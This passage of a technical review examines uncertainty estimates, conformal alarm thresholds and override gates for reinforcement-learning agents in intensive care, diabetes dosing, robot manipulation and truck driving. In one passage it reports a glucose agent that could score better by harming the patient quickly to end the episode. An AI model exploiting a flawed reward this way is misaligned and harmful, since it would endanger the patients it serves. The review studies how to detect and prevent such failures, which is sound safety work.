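The harmless noise hardly affected KV-DEC, but a version that monitors only the wrist camera separated noisy from clean images with an AUROC of 0.82. An alarm on that camera would often go off when the robot was doing fine. Keller and colleagues found mismatches for KV-DEC as well. Some alterations that it detected almost perfectly lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while some changes to the scene that it detected only moderately lowered it by about 40.

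The correlations of 0.75 to 0.79 compare types of alteration, each averaged over many attempts, so they do not measure how well a score predicts a single failure. The AUROC for failure within a task does measure this, and it rose to 0.79 for KV-DEC, 0.76 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for VFD once the test included alterations. It rose because the alterations made some starts visibly and seriously worse than others, so how well the scores would work on a deployed robot depends on how often the robot meets such disturbances. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that the relation is specific to the alterations they chose. They tested one type of policy in one simulator and did not test whether an alarm during an attempt would come before the failure.

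Together, the two studies support the claim for missing tasks and strong disturbances, but the evidence is much weaker for ordinary variation within a task the policy has learned.

### The clinical evidence

Clinical evidence is harder to obtain because few agents have treated patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies in which an agent learned treatment from existing records. Three studies evaluated the agent in a trial with patients, two in a simulated environment, and 45 on historical data. Historical data contain the failures of doctors' treatment, so they cannot directly show where an agent's own decisions would fail.

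Two older studies are relevant to this question but did not test it. In the 2022 sepsis study, Nanayakkara trained 25 networks on different samples of intensive-care records and measured how far their predicted return distributions were from the average prediction. This estimate of epistemic uncertainty was higher for patients who died than for survivors, and higher for patients whose measurements were unusual in the data. It rose as patients neared death and fell as survivors neared discharge.

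The spread of the predicted returns, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, fell sharply as patients approached death. Greater randomness in the outcome is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rising epistemic estimate. But there are still two others, because patients near death are both rarer and sicker than the rest. Suppose that severe illness makes patients more likely to have unusual measurements, and that uncertainty has no further connection with death:

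| Illness | High uncertainty: patients | High uncertainty: deaths | Low uncertainty: patients | Low uncertainty: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 40 | 2 (5%) | 760 | 38 (5%) |
| All | 140 | 42 (30%) | 860 | 78 (9%) |

Overall, patients for whom the agent's uncertainty is high die more than three times as often. Among equally ill patients, uncertainty makes no difference to the death rate, and a standard severity score would predict death better. A proper test would compare patients of similar severity to see whether those with higher uncertainty do worse.

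Even that test would concern deaths under the doctors' treatment. High uncertainty before a death shows that the agent had learned little about such patients, but not that its recommended dose was wrong. Training deliberately sampled states near death more often than they occur, but this repeated the same few records without adding new patients, so rarity remains a reasonable explanation for the high uncertainty.

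In the 2020 glucose study, Fox and colleagues trained a separate agent for each virtual patient and compared two ways of training on seven difficult patients. Catastrophic failure ended 2.05% of test runs when training always used the same random seed, which sets the meals and sensor noise, compared with 0.15% when every restart used a new seed. One patient, adult#009, accounted for much of the higher rate.

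More varied training removed most of the failures, as one would expect if they came from situations the agent had not learned. But Fox and colleagues did not estimate epistemic uncertainty, so their study cannot show whether the failures occurred in states where it was high. The concentration of failures in adult#009 is not evidence that the patient was unfamiliar to the agent, which had trained only on that patient.

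Another result from Fox and colleagues goes against the claim that failures gather where epistemic uncertainty is high. They took agents trained on one patient and continued training them on another. Before the agents had any data from the new patient, none of the test runs failed. After 100 simulated days, 0.5% failed, and by the end of training the rate was 0.22%. An alarm based on the amount of data from the new patient would therefore have given its strongest warning before the continued training, when no runs failed. Fox and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to treat too aggressively.

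A researcher could test this directly in the diabetes simulator by withholding some types of patient from training, recording the uncertainty at fixed times in each run, and counting the later failures in each range of uncertainty. The test could include some rare patients who are easy to treat and some common ones who are difficult, which would separate the effect of missing data from the effect of severity.

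### Failures that leave the score low

In the worked example, 12 of the 60 failures occurred among the 80% of episodes with the lowest scores. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would make the alarm useless. Such failures have several causes, so a tester should read the records of each failure to find its cause.

A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty stays low when bad luck causes a failure in a familiar state. For example, it is low for all sepsis patients of the common type described in the first section, although four in ten of them die. On a robot, recomputing the estimate during an attempt may still catch some of these failures, for instance if a slipping grip leads to an unfamiliar position before the object falls.

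Fox and colleagues describe a failure caused by a wrong reward. Their basic reward was a penalty for risky glucose levels, so it was always negative, and an episode ended when glucose became dangerously high or low. An agent could therefore avoid further penalties by harming the patient quickly. Suppose safe treatment incurs a penalty of 5 per step indefinitely, which totals 500 with a discount factor of 0.99. If a dangerous drop incurs a penalty of 100 per step but ends the episode after three steps, the total is about 297, so the drop scores better. Five networks trained with this reward would all rank the drop higher, because they would have learned the reward correctly. Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for ending an episode this way, and on a subset of six patients the failure rate fell from 4.2% to 0.2%.

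**The state description can omit what matters.** The missing lactate measurement in the first section is one example. Averaging over time can also hide information. Researchers often group irregular hospital records into fixed intervals, such as the four-hour steps of the sepsis model. If a patient's glucose is 50 mg/dL early in an interval and 170 later, the average is a healthy 110, which hides the dangerous low. An agent that learns from such averages can become very confident in its estimates for patients it cannot tell apart.

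Frost and colleagues tested this grouping in a simulated trial. They used 30 virtual patients with diabetes and let the time between insulin decisions vary from ten minutes to two hours. Three learning algorithms trained on the original records and on grouped versions of them, then treated virtual patients not used in training. Grouping the records reduced performance by up to 60%. With four-hour intervals, all the agents did worse than the policy that produced the data.

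The trial only partly illustrates the problem of omitted information, because grouping the data into time intervals also makes cause and effect appear reversed. In real intensive-care records, the median delay between a high glucose reading and an increase in insulin was 14 minutes. With one-hour intervals, two events that far apart fall into the same interval about 77% of the time. Frost and colleagues pair each dose with the average reading from the previous interval, so in these cases the high reading appears to result from the dose it prompted.

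Another version of the data kept every glucose reading but recorded each hour-long dose as six ten-minute decisions. Agents trained on it also did worse than those trained on the original records, so part of the damage came from a mismatch between the timing of decisions in training and in use.

Frost and colleagues did not compute uncertainty scores, so their trial cannot show whether an alarm would have gone off. It might have, since single readings can look unusual next to four-hour averages. In their check on historical data, however, a separate model trained on the same grouped records to estimate each agent's performance predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the agents achieved. The members of an ensemble trained on those records would probably make the same mistakes and agree with one another.

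In confident extrapolation, the true epistemic uncertainty is high but the estimator gives it a low score, so a better estimator would help. Failures caused by bad luck, a wrong reward or a missing measurement can have low scores even when the estimator works perfectly. The arm at the middle of the workbench was an invented example of confident extrapolation, and the policies that always fell outside the learned ANYmal simulator were a real one.

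The object tasks with moved objects in Lee and Har's study may be another case. Three of their five scores had an AUROC below 0.5 on these tasks, so the policy tended to look more certain in failed attempts than in successful ones. Lee and Har do not explain this result, but they note that VLA models sometimes ignore the instruction and repeat memorised movements. In a different suite, the policy picked up a bowl and put it down where the plate had stood during training. PFD caught that failure, but disagreement could be low in other such failures, because a firmly memorised movement may change little when the weights or the sampling noise change.

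The internal representation can also hide an unfamiliar input. When Keller and colleagues shifted the reported position of the robot's gripper by 3 cm, KV-CTX had an AUROC of 0.50 for detecting the shift. KV-CTX combines eight values for the robot's position with 2,880 values from the images and the instruction, so the other values probably masked the shift. A detector that used only the eight position values had an AUROC of 1.00.

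## Setting the alarm threshold

Designers must decide how high a detector's score has to be before the system raises an alarm. AUROC does not help with this decision because it compares scores across all thresholds. Designers rarely have examples of the faults and patients that should trigger the alarm, so they usually set the threshold from scores recorded in normal operation.

### A percentile or the maximum

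The simplest rule sets the threshold at a percentile of the normal scores. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags about 5% of normal cases, however good the detector is. A stricter rule sets the threshold at the highest normal score. On average, one new normal score in *n* + 1 exceeds the highest of *n* recorded ones, so the false-alarm rate depends on how much data the designer collected.

Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a stuck infusion pump raises the mean to 2. The agent makes one decision every four hours, and successive scores are independent:

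| Rule | Threshold | Normal scores flagged | Faulty scores flagged | Average decisions until the alarm | Faults still missed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 2.7 | 6% |
| Maximum of 999 scores | about 3.1 | 0.1% | 14% | 7.3 | 41% |
| Maximum of 9,999 scores | about 3.7 | 0.01% | 4% | 23 | 77% |

The AUROC is 0.92 in every row. The same effect occurred in OOD-RL-Bench, which used the maximum as its threshold and where PEDM's alarms came late. The maximum also depends on a single recorded score, so one sensor glitch in the data can raise it a lot.

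### The conformal rule

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that bound an error rate using only the ranks of past scores, with no assumption about the shape of their distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) includes a version for detecting outliers, which works as follows:

1. Finish training the agent and the detector.
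2. Score *n* normal cases that played no part in the training. These are the calibration scores.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
4. Compute *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and use the *k*-th smallest calibration score as the threshold.
5. Flag a new case if its score is above the threshold.

With 99 calibration scores and a target of 5%, *k* is 100 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when sorted with the other 99. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five ranks, which has a probability of 5%.

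This is nearly the same as taking the 95th percentile for large samples, but the difference matters for small ones. With 30 calibration episodes and a target of 1%, *k* is 31, but there are only 30 scores. Setting the threshold at the highest score still leaves a false-alarm rate of 1/31, or about 3.2%, and no finite threshold can guarantee a lower rate. A target of 1% needs at least 99 episodes.

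Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value. If high scores are the suspicious ones, it is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one}}{n+1}$$

and the alarm goes off when *p* is at most α. If three of the 99 calibration scores are at least as high as a patient's score, *p* is 0.04. A p-value has the same scale for every detector, so it is easier to show to staff than a raw score.

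Bates and colleagues warn that the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have drawn, whereas a hospital has only one. With 99 scores, about one set in ten gives a true false-alarm rate above 8%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability. For 90% confidence with 99 scores, the threshold has to be the 98th smallest score, which lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2%. The detector will then miss more faults, unless the designer collects more data.

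### The alarm burden

An agent that makes a decision every four hours for each of twenty patients makes 120 decisions a day. A 5% false-alarm rate would then produce six false alarms a day, and a 1% rate about one. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that the right target depends on the consequences of acting on an alarm. Six false alarms a day may be acceptable if each leads to a brief check, but probably not if each interrupts treatment.

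A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day for each patient and 5,760 for the ward. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the ward gets 288 false alarms a day, or one every five minutes. Returning to six a day requires lowering the rate to about 0.1%, which takes at least 959 calibration scores.

These alarms would cluster. A patient whose score stays high for an hour sets off twelve alarms in a row, which a nurse may treat as one. The false-alarm rate per decision is therefore a poor guide to the number of interruptions.

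### One score per stay

The conformal rule assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. Consecutive states of one patient violate this, because a patient who looks unusual at noon usually still looks unusual at four o'clock.

With three-day stays of 18 decisions, 99 consecutive states come from only about six patients. If one normal patient in ten has a chronic kidney disease that keeps the score high throughout the stay, there is a 53% chance that the six include no such patient. In that case, the threshold will be too low, and the alarm may flag patients with the disease at nearly every decision.

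A better method is to keep only the highest score from each stay. With 99 normal stays, the designer uses the 95th smallest of these maxima as the threshold. A new normal stay then has at most a 5% chance of any false alarm from admission to discharge. This method requires the patients to be exchangeable, but not their states. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a guarantee of this type for successful robot episodes. The new episode must not be longer than the maximum length used in calibration, because a longer one has more chances to produce a high score.

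Limiting false alarms per stay rather than per decision makes the alarm slower. If scores were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per decision would give 60% of normal stays at least one false alarm. Reducing that to 5% of stays requires a rate of 0.28% per decision. In the pump example, the alarm then catches 22% of faulty scores instead of 64%, and takes an average of 4.5 decisions to sound instead of 1.6, but the ward has a false alarm about once every three days instead of six times a day.

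This trade-off may partly explain why DEXTER+C was much slower than plain DEXTER in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, since DEXTER+C was the only detector with a threshold based on episode maxima. The study used 20 calibration episodes per agent, so the lowest per-episode false-alarm rate possible to guarantee was 1/21, or 4.8%.

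A single threshold for the whole episode has to be high enough for the stage with the highest normal scores. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) avoids this by calibrating a time-varying threshold on successful robot episodes, while still bounding the false-alarm rate for the whole episode.

### No guaranteed detection rate

Conformal calibration bounds the false-alarm rate on normal cases. It does not guarantee a detection rate, because the calibration data contain no anomalies. For example, a detector that outputs random numbers would meet a 5% false-alarm target but catch only 5% of anomalies.

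With thresholds set from normal data, all fifteen detectors in the comparison above flagged between 4.2% and 5.1% of normal steps, but their average detection delays ranged from 11 to 225 steps. To catch 95% of the anomalous steps, the best detector would have had to flag 12.8% of normal steps and the worst 82.9%. On the ward, those rates would mean about 15 and 99 false alarms a day.

Prashant and colleagues nevertheless claim a guaranteed detection rate for their detector, COTD. They define a transition as out of distribution if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. Since a single transition does not reveal its probability, their working condition compares the observed next state *s*₂ with the one expected from training:

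$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathbb{E}_{T_{\text{train}}}[s] \neq s_2\big) > \delta$$

COTD uses this method instead of comparing the two distributions directly because it is also meant to flag familiar states with highly random outcomes. If an ensemble is uncertain about a state's value but the transition is ordinary, COTD counts the transition as normal, on the grounds that the unfamiliar part must come later. It therefore loses the early warning that value uncertainty can provide.

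COTD consists of five conditional variational autoencoders, which reconstruct the next state with the current state as an extra input. To calibrate the detector, Prashant and colleagues run the agent for *M* steps in the training environment, pool the reconstruction errors of all five networks and sort them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error at position δ × 5*M* (rounded down) in this list. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition are at or above the threshold.

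This method is claimed to guarantee a detection rate of 1 − δ. With δ at 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of normal errors. If faults do not make errors smaller, each network's error will reach this threshold at least 95% of the time. The calibration data contain no faults, so they cannot test this assumption. Even if it holds, detection requires all five networks' errors to reach the threshold together, which could happen in as few as 75% of cases.

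The same threshold would also flag between 75% and 95% of normal transitions, or 90 to 114 decisions a day on the ward. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate. They use several networks to reduce false positives and leave further improvement to later work. Their calibration steps are consecutive, so they are not exchangeable.

They tested COTD on LunarLander, a four-legged robot called Ant, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. Each environment had 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with randomly perturbed actions and 500 with altered physics, such as a different gravity. The table compares COTD with UBOOD on uncertain states and with the better of PEDM and DEXTER on changed environments:

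| AUROC | Uncertain states: COTD | Uncertain states: UBOOD | Changed environment: COTD | Changed environment: PEDM or DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.657 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.747 | 0.706 |

COTD leads in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by a small margin. For perturbed actions alone, DEXTER did better in three of the four environments. The uncertain states were both rarely visited and highly random, so the first two columns cannot show whether COTD responds to missing knowledge or to randomness. AUROC does not depend on δ, so the experiments do not test the guarantee.

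### ConformalDQN and its successors

Conformal calibration can also limit which actions an agent may take. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024) used it this way for patients on ventilators in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*. They trained their agent, ConformalDQN, on the records of 29,270 patients in the MIMIC-IV database. They divided the first 72 hours into four-hour windows and described each patient by 44 variables. The agent chose one of 343 combinations of breath volume, airway pressure and oxygen concentration.

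One network estimates Q-values, and another estimates the probability *P*(*a*|*s*) that doctors would choose setting *a* in state *s*. The calibration score is 1 − *P* for the setting the doctors chose, computed on 2,927 patients set aside for calibration. A setting is permitted if its *P* is at least 1 − τ, where τ is the conformal threshold for α = 0.15. The permitted settings should include the doctors' choice in at least 85% of windows. The agent takes the permitted setting with the highest Q-value.

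The 85% refers to agreement with doctors, not to survival, and it is an average over all patients, so it could be much lower for a rare type of patient. When no setting is probable enough, the set is empty, which would be a natural time to raise an alarm. ConformalDQN instead picks the setting with the highest Q-value from all 343, which the filter was meant to prevent.

Eghbali and colleagues estimated 90-day survival at 83.9% under ConformalDQN, 81.7% under an earlier cautious agent called DeepVent and 74.9% under the doctors. The agents' figures come from a model fitted to historical records, since neither agent treated anyone. For an out-of-distribution test, the researchers selected the 5,942 patients with at least one initial measurement in the top or bottom 1%. An ordinary deep Q-network predicted returns above the maximum possible value of 1 for these patients, but ConformalDQN and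 DeepVent did not. This result is evidence against gross overestimation of returns by those two agents, but it does not measure how well the threshold identifies unfamiliar patients.

The later *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses conformal calibration during training instead. It divides ensemble disagreement by a conformal quantile of the one-step prediction errors, and the agent learns more cautiously where the ratio is high. UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine simulated movement tasks, compared with a published 81.6 for the method it extends, although Upadhyay tuned one setting separately for each task. Upadhyay describes the quantile as a scale factor that guarantees nothing about an individual state.

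*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) applies the idea to whole policies before deployment. It calibrates on policies with measured failure rates and bounds the chance of approving a policy that fails too often. With 152 test runs concentrated near the limits of safe operation, the wrong-approval rate was 4.4%, compared with 8.6% for 400 runs placed on a grid or at random. The bound assumes that the new policy is exchangeable with the calibration policies, which is doubtful if its designers used a new method.

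### Combining evidence over several steps

A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring two of the last three scores to exceed the 95th percentile. If scores are independent, the alarm rate on normal cases falls from 5% to 0.7%, and the alarm still detects the stuck pump within three decisions about 70% of the time. But it goes off at the first faulty score only about 6% of the time, because one of the two normal scores before it must also have been high by chance. Waiting for one more score takes four hours on the ward and five minutes with the faster controller, so the rule suits the controller much better.

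The reduction is smaller when high scores persist, since a normal patient with one high score will often have another. The designer should therefore calibrate the combined rule rather than the single scores. Here the combined score is the second highest of the last three scores, and the designer can apply the same conformal procedure to its maximum over each normal stay.

Combining p-values with a standard formula, such as Fisher's method, is riskier. Fisher's method adds up −2 ln *p* over several cases and compares the sum with a known distribution, but this comparison is valid only if the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that conformal p-values are dependent because they share one calibration set, so an unusually low set of calibration scores makes every new case look suspicious. With three times as many new cases as calibration scores, and large numbers of both, a nominal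 5% test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

When a system checks many patients at once, the designer may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers this measure, the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values, finds the largest rank *i* for which the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most *i*α/*m*, and flags all cases up to that rank. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this procedure keeps the share of false alarms at or below α on average. With 20 patients and α = 10%, a single alarm needs a p-value of at most 0.005, and so at least 199 calibration scores. An alarm is false if the patient was normal; an alarm for an unfamiliar patient counts as correct even if the agent's dose would have worked.

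### When the patients change

Suppose the ward starts admitting older patients, whose normal scores average 0.5 instead of 0. The threshold of 1.64 then flags 12.6% of their decisions. If all twenty patients belong to this group, false alarms rise from six a day to 15.

Recalibration means collecting normal stays from the new population and recomputing the threshold, without retraining the agent. With 20 beds and three-day stays, 99 stays take about 15 days to collect. Retraining the agent or the detector changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer applies.

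However, the additional alarms may be correct. If the agent has never learned to treat older patients, recalibrating on them will bring the alarm rate back to 5% by hiding the problem. Before these patients' stays are counted as normal, someone has to check that the agent's recommendations for them are sound.

Unnoticed faults in the new data have a similar effect. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why outliers among the calibration scores tend to make the rule too conservative. If the five highest of 99 scores come from faulty pumps, the threshold, which is the 95th smallest score, also comes from a faulty pump. The false-alarm rate falls to about 1% or less, and the alarm misses any fault that scores at or below the threshold.

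False-alarm rates can also differ widely between groups when the overall rate is 5%. If 80% of patients have a false-alarm rate of 1% and the other 20% have a rate of 21%, the average is still 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each group solves this if the groups are known in advance, but each group needs at least 19 calibration stays for a 5% target.

The same difficulty arises when robots start new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* notes that runtime monitors are normally calibrated without data from unseen tasks, although the false-alarm bound assumes exchangeability. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses changes in camera images and instructions by altering the failure detector's training and calibration data, while keeping the conformal method. This can help with the kinds of change its designers included.

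Upadhyay suggests online conformal methods as a next step for agents that are still learning. These methods keep adjusting the threshold as new results arrive. Using them on a ward would require someone to determine after each alarm whether the patient was normal.

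## What the system should do when a state is flagged

Flagging a state is useful only if the system's response is better than the action the agent would have taken. The starting point is Festor and colleagues' advice to monitor closely when the uncertainty comes mainly from chance and to trust the agent less when it lacks knowledge.

### Caution for chance, outside help for missing knowledge

For the common type of patient, with 2,000 records and 60% survival, handing the decision to a doctor gains little, because a doctor who sees the same measurements can't predict the next outcome much better than the agent can. It may even do harm, because the agent has learned the average effect of each dose well. It helps more if the agent chooses a dose whose bad outcomes are less severe, and if staff check the patient sooner, so they notice a bad turn while they can still correct it.

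An agent that learns the whole return distribution can make the first of these choices itself. Suppose the return is the number of days out of 28 without vasopressors, and each dose has three equally likely outcomes:

| Dose | Possible returns | Mean | Mean of the worst third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 16, 18, 20 | 18 | 16 |
| High | 6, 25, 26 | 19 | 6 |

An agent that maximises the average return picks the high dose, while a cautious agent that maximises the mean of the worst third of returns, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), picks the moderate one. If the return depends only on survival or death, the dose with the best average chance of survival is also the most cautious one, so the agent can respond to chance only by calling for closer monitoring.

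Switching a trained agent to cautious choices can also make it avoid a good dose. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* points out that a return distribution assumes the agent will keep acting as it did in training. If the agent trained to maximise the average return, the distribution includes risks from later actions that a cautious agent would never take.

Caution of this kind fails when epistemic uncertainty is high. The agent's estimate of the worst outcomes is then as unreliable as its estimate of the mean, so the dose that looks cautious may be dangerous. The decision needs information from somewhere else, such as a measurement, a standard protocol or a person. For the vasopressor agent, the four combinations look like this:

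| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A mildly ill patient like thousands of others, nearly all of whom recovered on this dose | Follow the recommendation and check at the usual interval |
| Low | High | The common type described above | Prefer the dose with the better worst outcomes and measure blood pressure more often |
| High | Low | The rare type, with four records, all survivors | Repeat any odd measurement, then let a doctor or a protocol set the dose |
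| High | High | Unusual vital signs, with a handful of similar records and mixed outcomes | Call a doctor at once and monitor closely |

The system should check epistemic uncertainty first and use the aleatoric estimate only if epistemic uncertainty is low. In practice, the last two rows therefore differ less than they seem to.

How much another measurement helps depends on why the state was flagged. If a sensor has slipped, a second reading will clear the flag. If the patient is unusual, a second reading will confirm it, but the agent will still have no records of similar patients. A new kind of measurement, such as blood lactate, may help the doctor a great deal, but an agent trained without it cannot use it.

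### A truck at a blocked junction

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (EQN) is an early example of a driving agent that uses both estimates to decide when to give up control. The agent has ten networks with fixed random priors, and each predicts the whole distribution of the return. The agent counts as confident in an action only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\operatorname{Var}_\tau\big[\mathbb{E}_k[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big] < \sigma_a^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\mathbb{E}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big] < \sigma_e^2$$

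Here *Z* is the value that network *k* predicts for quantile τ. The first condition limits the aleatoric estimate, which is the spread of the averaged quantiles. The second limits the epistemic estimate, which is the variance of the networks' means.

This combines the aleatoric term of the quantile-based split with the epistemic term of the mean-based split, so the two do not add up to the total variance. For networks A and B in the second section, the aleatoric estimate is 2.67 and the epistemic estimate is 0, while the total is 3.33. The missing 0.67 is the networks' disagreement about how variable the outcome is, and it counts towards neither threshold.

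If either condition fails, a backup policy takes over. It stops the truck at the stop line if that is still possible, and otherwise carries out the agent's own action. The researchers avoided a rule that always brakes because the truck could stop in the middle of the junction and cause more collisions.

The simulated truck is 12 metres long and has to cross a road where obstacles hide some of the traffic. Every second, the agent chooses to stop, keep its speed or go. The researchers made the other cars ignore the truck, which raises the number of collisions and makes the policies easier to compare, so the rates below say little about real roads. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,000 episodes of dense traffic like that in training:

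| Aleatoric threshold σ_a | Epistemic threshold σ_e | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 3.0 | None | 0.6% | 33.8 s |
| 2.0 | None | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

An ordinary deep Q-network had collisions in 4.0% of episodes. The settings in the fourth row leave a collision rate of 0.3%, which can be eliminated by either tightening the aleatoric threshold or adding an epistemic one. The first adds 24 seconds to the average crossing, and the second adds less than two seconds. The researchers explain that some dangerous situations were rare even in training, so the networks still disagreed about them. However, the difference is about three episodes in 1,000, and seeing no collisions in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%.

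To test the agent outside its training conditions, the researchers raised the crossing cars' top speed step by step from 15 metres per second, the maximum in training, to 25. The truck started close to the junction with a clear view, so that hidden traffic would not affect the result. Collisions became more frequent as the cars got faster when the agent had no epistemic threshold, but not when it had a strict enough one. In the same test, a related agent with only the epistemic estimate had almost no collisions under a strict threshold, but more of its episodes reached the 100-second limit without the truck crossing.

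The researchers did not report how often the backup policy took over, so crossing times and timeouts are the nearest measure of its use. They used the same backup for both kinds of uncertainty. This works at a junction, where waiting at the line is both the cautious action and a safe fallback and only causes a delay, but there is no equivalent action when treating patients on a sepsis ward.

### Gating by risk, by uncertainty and by both

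A system can also estimate danger directly. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) adds a safety critic to a robot that is still learning its task. The critic is an evidential network that estimates, for each proposed action, the risk of a future safety violation, such as excessive force, and the epistemic uncertainty about that risk. If either exceeds its threshold, a separate recovery policy replaces the action and moves the robot away from danger.

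They tested this on one real task, in which a robot arm plugs in a USB connector, and on two simulated ones. The table gives the success rate of the final policy and the average number of unsafe events during a training run:

| Task | Unsafe events, no override | Unsafe events, risk only | Unsafe events, both | Success, risk only | Success, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion (real) | 56 | 32 | 15 | 66% | 83% |
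| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 270 | 234 | 154 | 77% | 81% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 450 | 360 | 310 | 63% | 67% |

Over the three tasks, the combined gate had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than the risk gate and 31.1% fewer than a gate based only on uncertainty. These percentages imply about 695 events for the uncertainty gate, compared with 626 for the risk gate and 776 with no override. The uncertainty gate was therefore the weakest of the three. This makes sense, because once a robot has learned well that a movement jams the connector, its uncertainty about that movement is low even though the risk is high.

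With the same thresholds, the combined gate overrides every action that either single gate would. Some of its advantage may therefore come from intervening more often, although the extra overrides evidently did not stop the robot from learning the task.

Shithil and Liu also checked whether the uncertainty reflects missing data. They recorded 200 trajectories from one region where the USB task tends to fail, and trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of them. On the same 50 held-out trajectories, uncertainty fell each time the training data grew. This experiment covers only half of the test described in the second section, because they did not vary the randomness of the outcomes.

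On the USB task, the critic detected 82% of unsafe trajectories in the usual setup, but 57% when extra objects were in view or the cables were rearranged. Under those changed conditions, it still passed 91% of the safe trajectories.

### Reliability gained for each intervention

Overrides take time and can interrupt an agent that was doing well, so a comparison of gates should count them. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift*, Ghaleb, Allahloh and colleagues (2026) compared gates this way on a simulated robot arm that retrieves an object from a drawer or sorts a cluttered table. They changed the lighting, textures, object visibility and camera quality, separately and together.

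Their gate converts the policy's uncertainty into an estimated probability of failure, using 200 recorded episodes to calibrate it. Below 0.2, the robot carries on. Between 0.2 and 0.5, it pauses and takes another image from a slightly different angle. From 0.5 upwards, a conventional motion planner takes over. They compared this gate with an uncalibrated threshold that calls the planner immediately, and with a system that calls it only after something has gone wrong:

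| Controller | Success | Episodes with a collision | Interventions per episode | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 57.5% | 71.7% | 0 | 1.5 s |
| Planner after a failure | 61.0% | 72.4% | 1.5 | 2.0 s |
| Calibrated gate | 77.2% | 66.9% | 11.5 | 5.1 s |
| Uncalibrated threshold | 89.5% | 43.4% | 21.6 | 8.7 s |

These figures are averages over the altered conditions. In normal conditions, every controller succeeded in every episode. A collision is any contact above 5 newtons, so an episode can include one and still succeed.

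Ghaleb and colleagues describe the calibrated gate as a compromise that is more reliable than the policy alone and intervenes about half as often as the uncalibrated threshold. That description is fair for success, which rose by 1.7 percentage points per intervention with the calibrated gate and 1.5 with the uncalibrated threshold. But the uncalibrated threshold was about three times as efficient at reducing collisions, lowering them by 1.3 points per intervention compared with 0.4 for the calibrated gate. Someone who cares mainly about collisions would choose the uncalibrated threshold despite the extra time.

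Calibration rescaled the scores without reordering them, so the calibrated risk and the policy's raw confidence predicted failure with the same AUROC, 0.946. Calibration does make a threshold of 0.5 meaningful to operators. Disagreement between networks, the signal closest to epistemic uncertainty, had an AUROC of only 0.609. The study therefore supports gating by predicted failure much more than gating by missing knowledge.

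### Asking an expert

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, built a tool that asks an expert when five Q-networks disagree. For each treatment *a*, it divides the standard deviation σ of the networks' Q-values by the size of their mean μ, and it takes the largest ratio over all treatments:

$$u(s) = \tanh\!\Big(\max_a \frac{\sigma_a(s)}{|\mu_a(s)| + \epsilon}\Big)$$

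The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and tanh keeps the score below 1. The tool selects a state for a query if *u* is above 0.2, which means the standard deviation is more than about 20% of the mean for at least one treatment.

Dividing by the mean removes the scale of the reward, but it also inflates the ratio when the mean Q-value is near zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 5 gives a ratio of 0.02 and no query, while a mean of 0.3 gives a ratio of 0.33 and triggers one, although the networks disagree by the same amount. The tool rescales rewards to an average of zero, so Q-values near zero are quite possible. Because the formula uses the largest ratio, disagreement about a treatment that the agent would never choose can also trigger a query.

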